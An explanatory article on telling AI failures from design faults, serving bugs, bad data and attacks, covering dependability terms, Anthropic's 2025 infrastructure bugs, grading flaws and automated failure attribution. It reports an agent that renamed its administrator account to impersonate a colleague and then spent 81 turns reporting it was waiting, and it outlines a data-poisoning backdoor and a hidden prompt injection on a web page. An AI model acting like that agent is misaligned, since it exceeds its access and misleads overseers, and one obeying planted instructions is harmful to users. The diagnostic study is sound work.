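# Telling architectural AI failures apart from hardware faults, bad training data and attacks

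## What fails, what causes it and what sets it off

When an AI system gives a wrong answer or takes a wrong action, its operators need to know why. The cause may lie in the system's design, the hardware and software that run it, its training data or an attack, and each calls for a different repair. Engineers have sorted the causes of computer failures for decades, but AI failures are harder to sort. Much of an AI system's behaviour comes from training on data, so there may be no faulty line of code to find.

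A chatbot answering a question in English may drop in words of another language. El País' *Alerta por fallos recurrentes en ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT users have complained of stray Arabic, Hebrew, Chinese and Russian words. *为什么ChatGPT总爱在标题里塞色情赌博小广告？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, gives a longer history. Late in January 2026, developers noticed Chinese gambling advertisements in the output of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. In February, a developer asked a GPT-5.2 model to call a tool and got gambling slogans in Chinese and some Thai, although the system prompt was clean and web search was off. In April, one user suspected that someone had hacked the relay service he used to reach the model, but other users congratulated him on having the genuine GPT. By mid-August, the fragments were appearing in the titles of ordinary users' chats.

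After one evening of investigating, 爱范儿 tentatively suspects that junk entries in the model's vocabulary are the cause. Pinheiro (2026), in *Chinese Characters in ChatGPT*, concludes that the evidence establishes neither a common cause nor a coordinated attack. That caution seems right, because research on other systems has found several quite different causes for much the same symptom.

One cause of failure is a serving bug. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a misconfiguration that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (the words and word-pieces from which a model builds text) that rarely fit the context. As a result, some users who asked in English saw Thai or Chinese characters.

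Poor training data can also make a model switch out of the prompt's language. *SDRRL*, a training method that transfers a model's abilities from well-documented languages to poorly documented ones, uses many examples in which the question and answer are in different languages. *CC-Tuning* (2025) reports that models trained this way frequently switched languages, and attributes this to the mismatched examples. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison is between whole training methods, so it does not isolate the effect of those examples.

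A third candidate is the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024) explains that developers usually build it separately from the model, using a smaller dataset, so its vocabulary can contain tokens that rarely appear in the model's training data. An under-trained token in the input can cause faulty output. *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (2025) cites an earlier finding that GPT-4o's vocabulary contains phrases from Chinese pornography and gambling sites. That fits the fragments of 2026 rather well, but it doesn't explain why a model would produce these tokens when nobody has put them in the prompt.

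Attacks can also cause failures. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) continued training a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on a mixture of clean and doctored text. The doctored text taught it to switch from English to German after a particular phrase. Directly after this training, the model switched almost every time the phrase appeared, and it stayed in English when the phrase was absent or replaced by a similar one.

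And sometimes there is no bug or attacker to find. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, tested commercial models on answers in non-Latin scripts (so not on English) and found stray Chinese or Japanese characters in 0.57% of GPT-5-Chat's responses. They then looked inside a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, at the points where a wrong-language token became a candidate. That token ranked first 56.74% of the time, yet a token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time. Part of the explanation is arithmetic. A model scores each candidate token *i* by multiplying its internal state *h* with a learned vector *e* for that token:

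$$\text{score}_i = h \cdot e_i = \lVert h \rVert \, \lVert e_i \rVert \cos(h, e_i)$$

The length of *h* is the same for all candidates at a given step, so a token with a long vector can score highest on length alone. Training tends to give long vectors to the tokens of well-documented languages. Zhang and colleagues point out that this cannot explain confusion between English and Chinese, since tokens in both languages have long vectors.

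### From fault to failure

Investigators need separate words for a symptom and its causes. The standard terms come from dependability engineering, the study of when people can justifiably trust a computer system. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a *failure* as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

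In Anthropic's case the fault was the misconfiguration, the error was an inflated probability for, say, a Thai token, and the failure was the Thai word on the user's screen. An error need not get that far. If the server happens to draw a different token at that step, the inflated probability disappears and nobody notices anything. (Avižienis and colleagues stress that many errors never reach the outside of a system.)

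A fault can also remain in a system for years without effect. It is *dormant* until it produces an error, at which point it becomes *active*. The input or condition that activates an internal fault is called the *trigger*. In the doctored Pythia model, for example, the fault in the learned numbers stays dormant however much ordinary English the model processes, and becomes active when the phrase appears. The trigger is usually the most visible part of a failure but the least useful for working out what to repair.

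The chain repeats at the next level up, where a failed component's wrong output is an external fault for the component that depends on it. Suppose a filter lets gambling spam into the text that developers use to build a tokenizer. The filter's failure is a fault for the tokenizer, and the tokenizer's junk entries are a fault for the model. If the model then outputs a gambling slogan, either fault could be called the cause.

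The definition deliberately leaves room for judgement here. In *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, a forerunner of the 2004 paper, Avižienis, Laprie and Randell noted that anyone can keep asking why the circuit failed or why the programmer made the mistake. The concept of a fault "serves to stop recursion", and people stop at different causes. A repair shop and a semiconductor physicist will name different causes for the same dead chip, and both can be right. In the spam example, a data engineer would name the filter and a model developer the vocabulary.

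Statistics on the causes of failures depend on how far back each failure is traced. *Dependability and its Threats*, a set of conference slides by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, attributes 40–50% of the non-malicious faults in large controlled systems, such as airliners and telephone networks, to people interacting with the system. A footnote adds that deeper analysis can often trace these to faults in development, which would move some accidents from "operator error" to "design". The figures are more than twenty years old and don't cover AI, but any count of AI failures by cause could shift in the same way.

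An investigator can reproduce the activation of a *solid* fault at will, but an *elusive* fault becomes active only under rare combinations of internal state and input. An elusive design fault and a passing hardware disturbance look much the same from outside, so the 2004 framework groups them together as intermittent faults. The fact that a failure happens only sometimes is therefore weak evidence for bad hardware. Investigators also often find several coexisting faults, so finding one does not rule out a second.

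### Eight viewpoints on a fault

Avižienis and colleagues describe each fault from eight viewpoints, each with two possible values. The table lists the viewpoints and applies them to two faults from the 2004 paper, an *exploit* (a script that takes advantage of a weakness in a system) and an *unchecked buffer* (a typical example of such a weakness).

| Viewpoint | Possible values | The exploit | The unchecked buffer |
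|---|---|---|---|
| Phase of creation or occurrence | development, operational | operational | development |
| System boundary | internal, external | external | internal |
| Phenomenological cause | natural, human-made | human-made | human-made |
| Dimension | hardware, software | software | software |
| Objective | malicious, non-malicious | malicious | non-malicious |
| Intent | deliberate, non-deliberate | does not apply | non-deliberate |
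| Capability | accidental, incompetence | does not apply | either |
| Persistence | permanent, transient | left open | permanent |

Eight viewpoints with two values each would give 256 combinations, but many make no sense. For example, objective and competence don't apply to cosmic rays. Avižienis and colleagues count 31 likely combinations and expect that others may find more. The lecture slides *Threats to dependability* explain that software faults in this scheme cover data as well as programs, so training data fits in.

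The 2004 paper then sorts the 31 kinds of fault into three groups. Development faults arise while people build the system, physical faults affect hardware, and interaction faults come from outside during use. The groups overlap on purpose, so a fault can belong to more than one. A chip that leaves the factory with a defect has a fault that is both developmental and physical. In one of the paper's own examples, someone heats a computer's memory with a hairdryer to get round its security, which is both a physical fault and an interaction fault.

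### Why an attack needs something to attack

A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program reserves for incoming data. If the programmer forgot to check the length of that data, an input that is too long overwrites neighbouring memory. The flaw may cause no harm for years because nobody sends such an input. Then an intruder writes a script that sends one, overwriting the memory with contents chosen to give the intruder control of the machine.

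That break-in involved two faults, and the table shows how little they have in common. The intruder's script is an external, malicious fault introduced during use, while the missing check is an internal, innocent mistake made during development. An incident report that records the break-in only as an "attack" or only as a "software flaw" leaves out one of the two faults.

The general term for the inner half is *vulnerability*, an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system. In their opening definitions, Avižienis and colleagues call a prior vulnerability "necessary" for an external fault to cause an error, but they later write that interaction faults "usually" need one. The weaker statement is easier to defend. They compare an intrusion with radiation that gets into a machine for lack of shielding. If every missing protection counts as a fault, the strict claim is true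 almost by definition, because some protection would always have helped. The claim is informative only once someone has specified what the system was supposed to withstand. For example, failing inside a nuclear reactor shows a design flaw in the reactor's control computer, but not, in any useful sense, in a laptop.

Designers sometimes create a vulnerability knowingly, by leaving out a protection to save money or make a system easier to use. A vulnerability can also be malicious, as when a developer plants a secret way in for a later intruder.

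### The parts of a language-model system

An explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces a language model's behaviour to its data, training goal, architecture, the system around it and the context of the conversation. Working out where a fault lies requires a slightly finer division of these sources.

*Training data* is the material a model learns from. *Poor data* is training data that is wrong, missing, skewed or duplicated without anyone intending harm. CSET gives the example of a medical model that learned to predict disease from the watermarks hospitals put on their X-rays.

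The *training objective* is the quantity that training optimises. At first, this is how well the model predicts the next token. If the model confidently predicts "the" after "to be or not to", it receives a large penalty, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make "be" more likely. Later stages reward answers that people prefer or that are correct.

The training objective alone can cause a failure. *ChatGPT's goblin problem*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI found its models had begun to mention goblins unusually often. A "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward that tended to score an answer higher if it contained the word "goblin" or "gremlin". Zhang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for some foreign words in model output. If a reward depends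 only on whether the final answer is correct, it does not discourage the model from mixing languages in the reasoning before that answer.

The *model architecture* is the fixed design of the network. It includes attention (which lets the network use other parts of the text as it processes each token), the position encoding (which represents the order of the tokens) and the tokenizer. The *weights* are the numbers that training adjusts within that design. Two models can share an architecture and differ in every weight, so recurring bad behavior in one model is poor evidence that its architecture is at fault.

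The *serving stack* is everything that runs the trained model for users: hardware, compilers, numerical code, the routing of requests to servers, and settings such as how the software draws the next token from the model's probabilities. The stray Thai characters in the output of Anthropic's model came from the serving stack.

Finally, the *system design* is how developers connect the model to prompts, tools, memory, permissions and other models. It determines, for instance, whether an assistant that reads e-mail can also send it.

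"Architecture" has two senses, and people often switch between them without saying so. CSET uses "neural architecture" for the network and "system architecture" for the scaffolding around it. Who can fix a problem depends on which of the two is at fault. A company that rents a model can quickly change the model's permissions and tools, but it can't change the tokenizer. An *architectural failure* is one whose fault lies in either architecture, so the label is of little use unless the writer specifies which.

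### Where a fault sits and who set it off

Three kinds of attack are common in the literature on language models. *Poisoning* means placing material in training data to change how a model behaves. A *backdoor* is a form of poisoning whose effect appears only when a trigger is present, as in the German-switching Pythia model. *Prompt injection* means getting a system to treat text from an untrusted source as an instruction. *Jailbreaking* means getting a model to produce what its safety training taught it to refuse. Poisoning happens during development, while prompt injection and jailbreaking usually happen during use.

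An English-speaking user asks a web assistant to summarise a page. Somebody has hidden an instruction in the page to reply in Thai, and the assistant does. This is the foreign-word symptom again with another cause, and like the break-in it involves two faults. The hidden instruction is external and malicious, while the weakness that let the assistant treat web text as an instruction is internal and non-malicious.

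A failure can be both adversarial and architectural. It is both when an attacker exploits a weakness in the design of the network or in the way the developers connected the model to the web. The term "adversarial" refers to who acted and why, which the 2004 framework calls the viewpoint of objective, while "architectural" refers to where the fault is.

"Hardware" and "data" also describe where the fault is. The hairdryer attack is adversarial and involves a hardware fault, while poisoning is adversarial and involves a fault in the data and, after training, in the weights. An investigator who treats design, hardware, data and attack as four alternatives is therefore choosing between explanations that can all be true at once.

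The same weakness can make the assistant answer in Thai without any attack. Suppose the web page is a language course, and the line "Now answer in Thai" is an exercise for its students, in plain view. The assistant obeys it. Blocking malicious pages would not help, because this page is not malicious.

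## Finding the cause by changing one thing at a time

A Thai word in an English answer looks the same whether it came from a misconfigured server, a junk vocabulary entry or an instruction hidden in a web page, so an investigator can't find the cause from the answer alone. They have to change one possible cause, hold everything else fixed and see whether the failure rate changes.

The investigator first saves the record of the failure and confirms that it is a failure. They then rerun the same weights and input on a trusted serving stack, and after that rerun with the untrusted input removed or replaced. They vary the training data only after these steps, and the architecture last. The early steps take little work and are easy to undo, while the last two can mean training a model again. The early steps also need to come first because a comparison of two architectures is unreliable if a faulty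 server ran one of them.

Only changes to the model architecture, such as a new tokenizer, have to wait until the end. Engineers can change the system design much earlier, because withdrawing a tool or a permission takes minutes. If the system is doing harm, they should make these changes as soon as somebody has saved the record.

### Saving the record

The record should hold the model version, the settings, the full input, the machine that handled the request and the time. The full input includes the user's question, the system prompt, any pages or files the system fetched, the results of its tool calls and whatever it had in memory. The machine and the time matter because a serving bug can affect only some servers or last only a few days.

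The final answer is rarely enough to explain why an agent, a model that works through a task in many steps using tools, has failed. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) recommends keeping the whole *trajectory*, the sequence of reasoning steps, tool calls and observations, because many failures are visible nowhere else. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, which was logged in as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The last turn alone would show only that the agent was waiting.

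The account still had its new name when the run ended, so a second run in the same simulated company would start from different conditions. A useful record therefore includes the state of the surrounding systems, or a copy to restore them from.

Simulated users also need to stay the same between tests. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping the model, prompt, memory and random seed constant when a language model plays a human role, because a simulated customer who always cooperates can make an agent look more reliable than it is. The paper doesn't test this method, but *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) supports the concern. It describes a detector that tries to identify failed runs from the wording of the transcript. When Naagarajan and Streif replaced the model that played the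 customer but kept the agent and its settings the same, the detector's score fell from 0.805 to 0.547, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

### Checking the grade

An answer that a benchmark marks wrong may be right. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that are graded by running tests on a model's code. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. The rate among the other 362 problems is probably lower, since tests that reject correct code make models fail more often.

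A developer who took those 82 failures at face value could have spent months looking for a weakness in the model. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. This inflates scores, because a model may pass by remembering the answer instead of solving the problem.

A simple check is to run a solution known to be correct through the grader. If it fails, the fault is in the grader. Open-ended tasks are harder to check because, as Huo and colleagues point out, the same question can have several equally acceptable answers. A person who reads the answer without seeing the mark can catch some of the grader's mistakes.

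A second language model can be an unreliable judge of whether a run failed. Naagarajan and Streif asked one to grade 660 runs of a customer-service agent, of which 596 had failed. The judge called 99% of the runs failures. Its verdicts would therefore have been right about 90% of the time, but its confidence separated failed runs from successful ones no better than chance. The judge was reading the conversation, while success depended on the final state of a database. Many failed runs and some successful ones ended in a polite hand-off to a human.

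### Rerunning the same weights and input

If the failure is real, the next step is to run the same weights on the same input on a serving stack that has given correct results before. A failure that disappears there points to the original stack. Anthropic's stray Thai characters would have disappeared in such a test, because their cause was a misconfiguration and not the model. A failure that persists makes a serving fault less likely, although two stacks can share a bug if they share software. (The tests specific to hardware and serving come in the next section.)

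One clean rerun proves little, because the software usually draws tokens at random. Suppose a failure occurs in 4% of runs. The chance of seeing none in 50 runs is

$$0.96^{50} \approx 0.13$$

so an investigator who declares the problem solved after 50 clean runs will be wrong about one time in eight even if the change did nothing. It takes 74 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. It also helps to rerun the original stack over the same period, since the failure may have stopped there too. Huo and colleagues note that developers often can't tell whether a failure came from a genuine defect, an unlucky sample or a condition in the environment, and that current testing tools do little to help them replay it.

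### Removing or replacing untrusted input

The investigator then returns to the failing input and replaces any text from a source the operator has no reason to trust, such as a web page, an e-mail or an uploaded file. The replacement should be harmless text of the same length and format, so that only the content changes. This is better than deleting the text, which would also shorten the input.

If a failure stops after this change, its trigger was in the replaced text. The test can't establish what anyone intended, as the language-course page showed. It also doesn't rule out a fault in the system, which still has the weakness that let the page take control, so another page could trigger the same failure.

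### Varying the training data and the architecture

Testing the data or the architecture is slow because it requires retraining. To test the data, developers train two models that differ only in the suspect examples and compare how often each fails. To test the architecture, they keep the data and change the design. Either comparison needs several training runs of each version, because two models trained on identical data from different random starting points will also differ a little.

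Developers can run these experiments with less compute by using a smaller model or by continuing training from a partly trained one, as Souly and colleagues did with Pythia. However, the results may not carry over to the full-sized model.

It can also be hard to change only one thing. A new tokenizer cuts the same text into different pieces, so the model gets different training examples from an unchanged dataset. Removing bad examples makes a dataset smaller unless somebody replaces them. Developers try to make the smallest change they can and write down what else changed as a result.

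### The test for an architectural failure

A failure is architectural if it persists with sound data, working hardware and no attack, and disappears when the design changes. Both conditions are necessary because the first only rules out the other known causes, and there may be others.

For example, someone investigating ChatGPT's goblins who had ruled out the data, the servers and the users' questions would have blamed the architecture, but the cause was the training objective.

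A process of elimination can also miss faulty training code. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes an error in TRL, a widely used open-source library for training language models. A miscalculated correction made the training updates wrong, but the usual measure of training progress kept improving. A contributor found the error only by comparing the code with another developer's published specification. So the training objective and code have to stay fixed while the design changes.

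Some design changes remove a failure only by removing a useful function. An assistant with no web access can't obey instructions on a web page, but it can't summarise the page either, and few people would call web access a design fault. The evidence that the design caused the failure is much stronger when the changed system still does the job people built it for.

Passing a single-factor test is enough to show that a failure is architectural, but failing the test doesn't rule that out. The test will miss a design flaw that stays dormant until an attacker finds it, because such a flaw hardly shows with honest input.

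### What each party can test

How far an investigator gets depends mostly on access. The table compares a chat app user, a company whose software sends requests to another company's model (an API customer), and the model's developer.

| Test | Chat user | API customer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save the record | the conversation, the time and the displayed model name | also its own prompts, settings and tool results | also the machine, software build and exact weights |
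| Check the grade | yes | yes | yes |
| Rerun on a trusted stack | no | only if another provider runs the same weights | yes |
| Replace untrusted input | only pages and files the user supplied | everything the customer sends | yes |
| Change the system design | can switch some features off | can change its own tools, memory and permissions | yes, except in customers' products |
| Vary the training data | no | no, though some providers allow extra training | yes |
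| Vary the model architecture | no | no | yes |

Models with downloadable weights are an exception. Anyone with enough hardware can run them on a second stack, and sometimes retrain them.

For a closed model, an outsider can establish that a failure is real, how often it happens and what triggers it. But if the trigger is an ordinary English question, the cause could be a serving bug, poor data, poisoned data, an under-trained token or a badly chosen reward, and the outsider has no test to tell these apart. This is why the Chinese gambling slogans of 2026 produced so many theories. The user who suspected his relay service could have tested it by sending the same request directly to OpenAI, but that would not have shown why the model could produce such slogans.

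Waiting to see whether a failure stops doesn't help much either, because it may stop after the provider repairs a server, changes the system prompt or quietly replaces the model. Bajaj lists silent updates by the provider as a separate class of failure, and gives three cases that users would all report as "wrong output": an invented court citation, an outdated regulation from a stale search index, and a change in behaviour after a silent update. Each needs a different repair. An API customer could fix the search index without help, but could do little about the update except detect it by sending the same test questions every day.

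### When two causes work together

Changing one thing at a time can mislead when two causes depend on each other. In an invented example, a web assistant sometimes answers in a language its user did not ask for. Its developers suspect a design flaw: the system mixes text from web pages with the user's request. They also know that some of the pages contain hidden instructions. They test all four combinations, with and without the mixing and with and without the hidden instructions, which statisticians call a *factorial* experiment.

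| | No hidden instruction | Hidden instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Web text kept apart (no flaw) | 2% | 3% |
| Web text mixed in (flaw) | 4% | 60% |

The flaw alone adds 2 percentage points to the failure rate and the attack alone adds 1. If the effects simply added up, the two together would give 5%. The real figure is 60%. The difference is the *interaction*:

$$60 - 4 - 3 + 2 = 55 \text{ points}$$

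Developers who started from the healthy system and introduced one problem at a time would conclude that neither the flaw nor the attack matters much. If they started from the failing system and removed one problem at a time, each would seem responsible for nearly all of the 58-point rise, because removing the flaw cuts the rate by 57 points and removing the attack cuts it by 56. Those cuts add up to 113 points, nearly twice the actual rise.

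It's natural to ask for a fair division of the 58 points. A common answer is the *Shapley value*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the gains of cooperation. It introduces the causes in every possible order, notes how much each one adds when its turn comes, and takes the average. If the flaw comes first it adds 2 points, and the attack then adds 56. If the attack comes first it adds 1, and the flaw then adds 57. So:

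$$\text{flaw} = \frac{2 + 57}{2} = 29.5 \qquad \text{attack} = \frac{1 + 56}{2} = 28.5$$

The shares add up to 58, but the split is a convention. Each cause gets its own small effect plus half of the interaction, and we can't tell from the four measurements whether half is right. A court might assign the whole interaction to the attacker, who acted on purpose, while an engineer might assign it to the flaw.

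The split even depends on how people count the causes. Suppose the flaw is described in more detail, as two missing checks, either of which would have prevented the failure. The same method now splits the points among three causes, giving each 19.3. The attacker's share falls by about a third, although the system and the failure rates haven't changed.

"What should we fix?" has a firmer answer. Separating web text from the user's request brings the failure rate under attack from 60% down to 3%, whoever deserves the blame. Its value in everyday use depends on how common attacks are. If a fraction *p* of pages contains a hidden instruction, the repair lowers the overall failure rate by

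$$2(1-p) + 57p = 2 + 55p \text{ points}$$

With one page in a hundred hostile, that is 2.55 points. The benefit grows if attackers discover that the trick works. Removing hostile pages would in theory help almost as much, but the developers don't control who writes web pages, and a filter that catches the current wording may miss new wording. Developers still have to weigh the cost of each repair, but they can measure or estimate all of these things. They could not establish by measurement that the attacker's true share is 28.5 points.

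A full factorial test of five suspected causes covers 32 combinations, and each additional cause doubles that number. A workable compromise is to start from the failing case, remove the suspected causes one at a time, and test all combinations of only those whose removal makes a difference. This can miss a case in which either of two faults is enough to cause the failure, because removing one leaves the other in place. If no single removal helps, the next step is to remove them in pairs.

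### Letting a model find the faulty step

An agent's run may have a hundred steps, and testing each by hand is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to read the record and identify the step that went wrong. They call this *automated failure attribution*.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard benchmark, Who&When, built from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. The tasks were real-world questions, many of which required searching the web. A program had assembled most of the systems, one for each question. The other 58 runs came from Magentic-One, a more mature system designed by hand.

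The benchmark asks for the *decisive error*, whose definition is a counterfactual test applied to steps. Replace the action at step *t* with a correct one, let the later steps adjust, and see whether the run now succeeds. The decisive error is the earliest step for which it does:

$$t^* = \min \{\, t : \text{the run fails, but succeeds once step } t \text{ is corrected} \,\}$$

Three experts spent about 84 hours in all assigning the labels by reading the logs and, where necessary, visiting the websites the agents had used. They were unsure of between 15% and 30% of their first judgements and settled those by discussion. They did not rerun the systems to get the labels, so the labels are careful opinions about what would have happened.

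Zhang, Yin and colleagues then tested GPT-4o. It named the right agent in 53.5% of cases when given the whole log at once, and the right step in 14.2% when given the log one step at a time. No single method achieved both figures. Random guessing would have scored about 21% for agents and 12% for steps. The right agent is easier to identify than the right step, because one agent usually takes many steps and a guess can name the right agent but the wrong step.

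Results improved considerably in 2026. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model map which earlier results each step used, then trace the error back along those links. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar map and lets the model consult the original log as it works. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) uses fixed rules to pick out the steps that fed into the final answer, which reduces the computation needed.

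| Result | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o | Who&When, both kinds | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Luo and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Who&When, both kinds | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Deng and colleagues, GLM-5.2 | Who&When, both kinds | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Bakish and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, program-built teams | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 | Who&When, Magentic-One | 63.8% | 29.3% |
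| Luo and colleagues, GLM-5.3-Flash | LongRCA, 156 steps on average | 52.3% | 23.6% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. For example, Luo and colleagues gave their model the correct answer to each Who&When question, and Bakish and colleagues did not. The drop on longer runs is still clear. The program-built teams took about nine steps per run, and Magentic-One took about 52. People most need help with long runs, but on LongRCA, a benchmark of 1,140 much longer runs, the best method named the exact step less than a quarter of the time and came within five steps of it in 36% of runs.

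Deng and colleagues also report a much higher score, finding the right step in 80.3% of 300 runs from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark with deliberately inserted errors. But only 89 of those runs involved several agents. The rest were single-agent runs, which *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out of its own tests because attribution scores on them are already close to the maximum. The same model scored 69.7% when simply shown the whole log.

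The labels are also open to question. Naagarajan and Streif replayed 596 failed runs of an agent that serves airline and shop customers to find the point after which success became impossible. Only 66 runs had such a point. In most of the others, the agent gave up while the task was still achievable, so by convention the labelled step was the one where it gave up. On three sets of such runs, a rule that always names the last step, regardless of what the run contains, was right between 67% and 96% of the time. Fixed rules like this do less well on Who&When, where the best fixed position scores only 12% on the Magentic-One runs and 16% on the rest, so the 2026 results do reflect some skill. GPT-4o's best score on the Magentic-One runs in 2025 was 8.8%, below the fixed rule's 12%.

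A more awkward problem is that the labels can only name an agent, even when the failure began elsewhere. Wang and colleagues searched the raw Who&When logs and found that in 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs, the model provider's content filter had rejected a request and crashed the run. In 25 of them, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark labels an agent as the cause in all 25, and in 21 of those the filter had rejected a different agent's request. Some of the labeled agents may well have made mistakes earlier. Still, a method that attributes a crash caused by the provider's filter to the web-browsing agent will be scored as correct.

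The same paper suggests that many failures have no single cause. A language model annotated 95 failed runs for the paper and recorded a second, independent fault in 34 of them. No human has checked those annotations, so the figure is rough. But a benchmark that accepts only one step per run cannot record the second fault.

Automated attribution also identifies a step without explaining why it went wrong. The cause could be the model's weights, a tool, a hidden instruction or a faulty chip, and engineers can seldom tell which from a log of the conversation. Attribution is probably most useful for choosing where to intervene first. An engineer can correct the suspected step, rerun the task from there and see whether it now succeeds. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tried this with their own method. There is some indirect evidence that the diagnoses are useful. When Deng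 and colleagues fed theirs into a system that writes improved instructions for agents, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 points higher than with the same system without them.

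## Ruling out hardware and serving faults

A transcript shows what a model wrote, but not which machine or software ran the model. To find a serving fault, investigators have to compare many requests and look at when and where the failures happened.

A serving fault usually starts on a particular date, when somebody deploys new software or a machine begins to fail, whereas a flaw in the weights is present from the model's release. The date is weak evidence by itself, because providers also replace models and edit system prompts on particular dates. The evidence is stronger if the failure rate also differs between machines, regions or providers that run the same model. A flaw in the weights should cause failures at about the same rate everywhere, as long as every server gets similar questions, which testers can ensure by sending each one the same fixed set. The best evidence of a serving fault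 is that the failure disappears when the same weights run elsewhere.

### Three faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, and offers them through the cloud services Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex AI. Early in August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. The complaints looked like normal variation in feedback, so Anthropic didn't investigate until late in the month. According to Anthropic's September postmortem, three faults had overlapped.

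The earliest was a routing error. From 5 August, some requests for the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for an upcoming million-token context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once). At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests over its servers sent many more short requests to those servers, and the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. The rate peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

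The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose message went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one go there too. Some people got repeated bad answers while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

The misconfiguration that produced the stray Thai and Chinese characters dates from 25 August and also put obvious syntax errors into code. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when engineers undid the change. Bedrock and Vertex AI customers never had this problem, because the misconfiguration was only on the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own API.

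The hardest fault to diagnose was in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a particular chip. Before Claude draws a token, its software makes a shortlist of the most probable ones. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token was sometimes missing from the shortlist. The model computed its probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to more precise 32-bit numbers, so different steps sometimes ranked different tokens as the most probable. The engineers added a workaround.

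On 25 or 26 August 2025 (the postmortem gives both dates), they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug. To save time, the software found the most likely tokens with an approximate method, whose mistakes should affect only very unlikely tokens. But the compiled version returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests.

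The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. A short test program that reproduced it on TPUs gave correct results on ordinary processors, which ruled out an error in the program's own logic. Anthropic first saw the bug in Haiku 3.5 and undid the change there on 4 September. It then noticed that user complaints about Opus 3 fitted the same bug, and undid the change there on 12 September. Engineers could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4, but they undid the change there too and switched to an exact method.

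These faults were in routing, a configuration and a compiler, so replacing the chips would not have fixed them. A failure that occurs on only one type of chip can easily look like a defect in that chip, even when the cause is software that runs only on it.

Anthropic's evaluations missed these faults, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues*, the software engineer Mike Hearn points to an apparent lack of unit tests, which check one piece of code against a known right answer. The criticism seems fair for the compiler bug, since comparing the approximate shortlist with an exact one needs no statistics. But such a test would have caught the bug only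 if it covered the affected configurations.

### How many trials a comparison needs

Evaluations do need statistics, and small declines are surprisingly hard to detect. Suppose a healthy system answers 80% of questions correctly and a faulty one 77%. An investigator wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of noticing the fall if it is real. The usual formula gives the number of independent trials for each system:

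$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, (0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.77 \times 0.23)}{(0.80 - 0.77)^2} \approx 2{,}940$$

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% false-alarm rate and the 80% chance of detecting a real fall. The second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance. Because the difference is squared, detecting a ten-point fall, from 80% to 70%, takes only about 290 trials per system. With 500 questions per system, the investigator would detect the three-point fall about one time in five.

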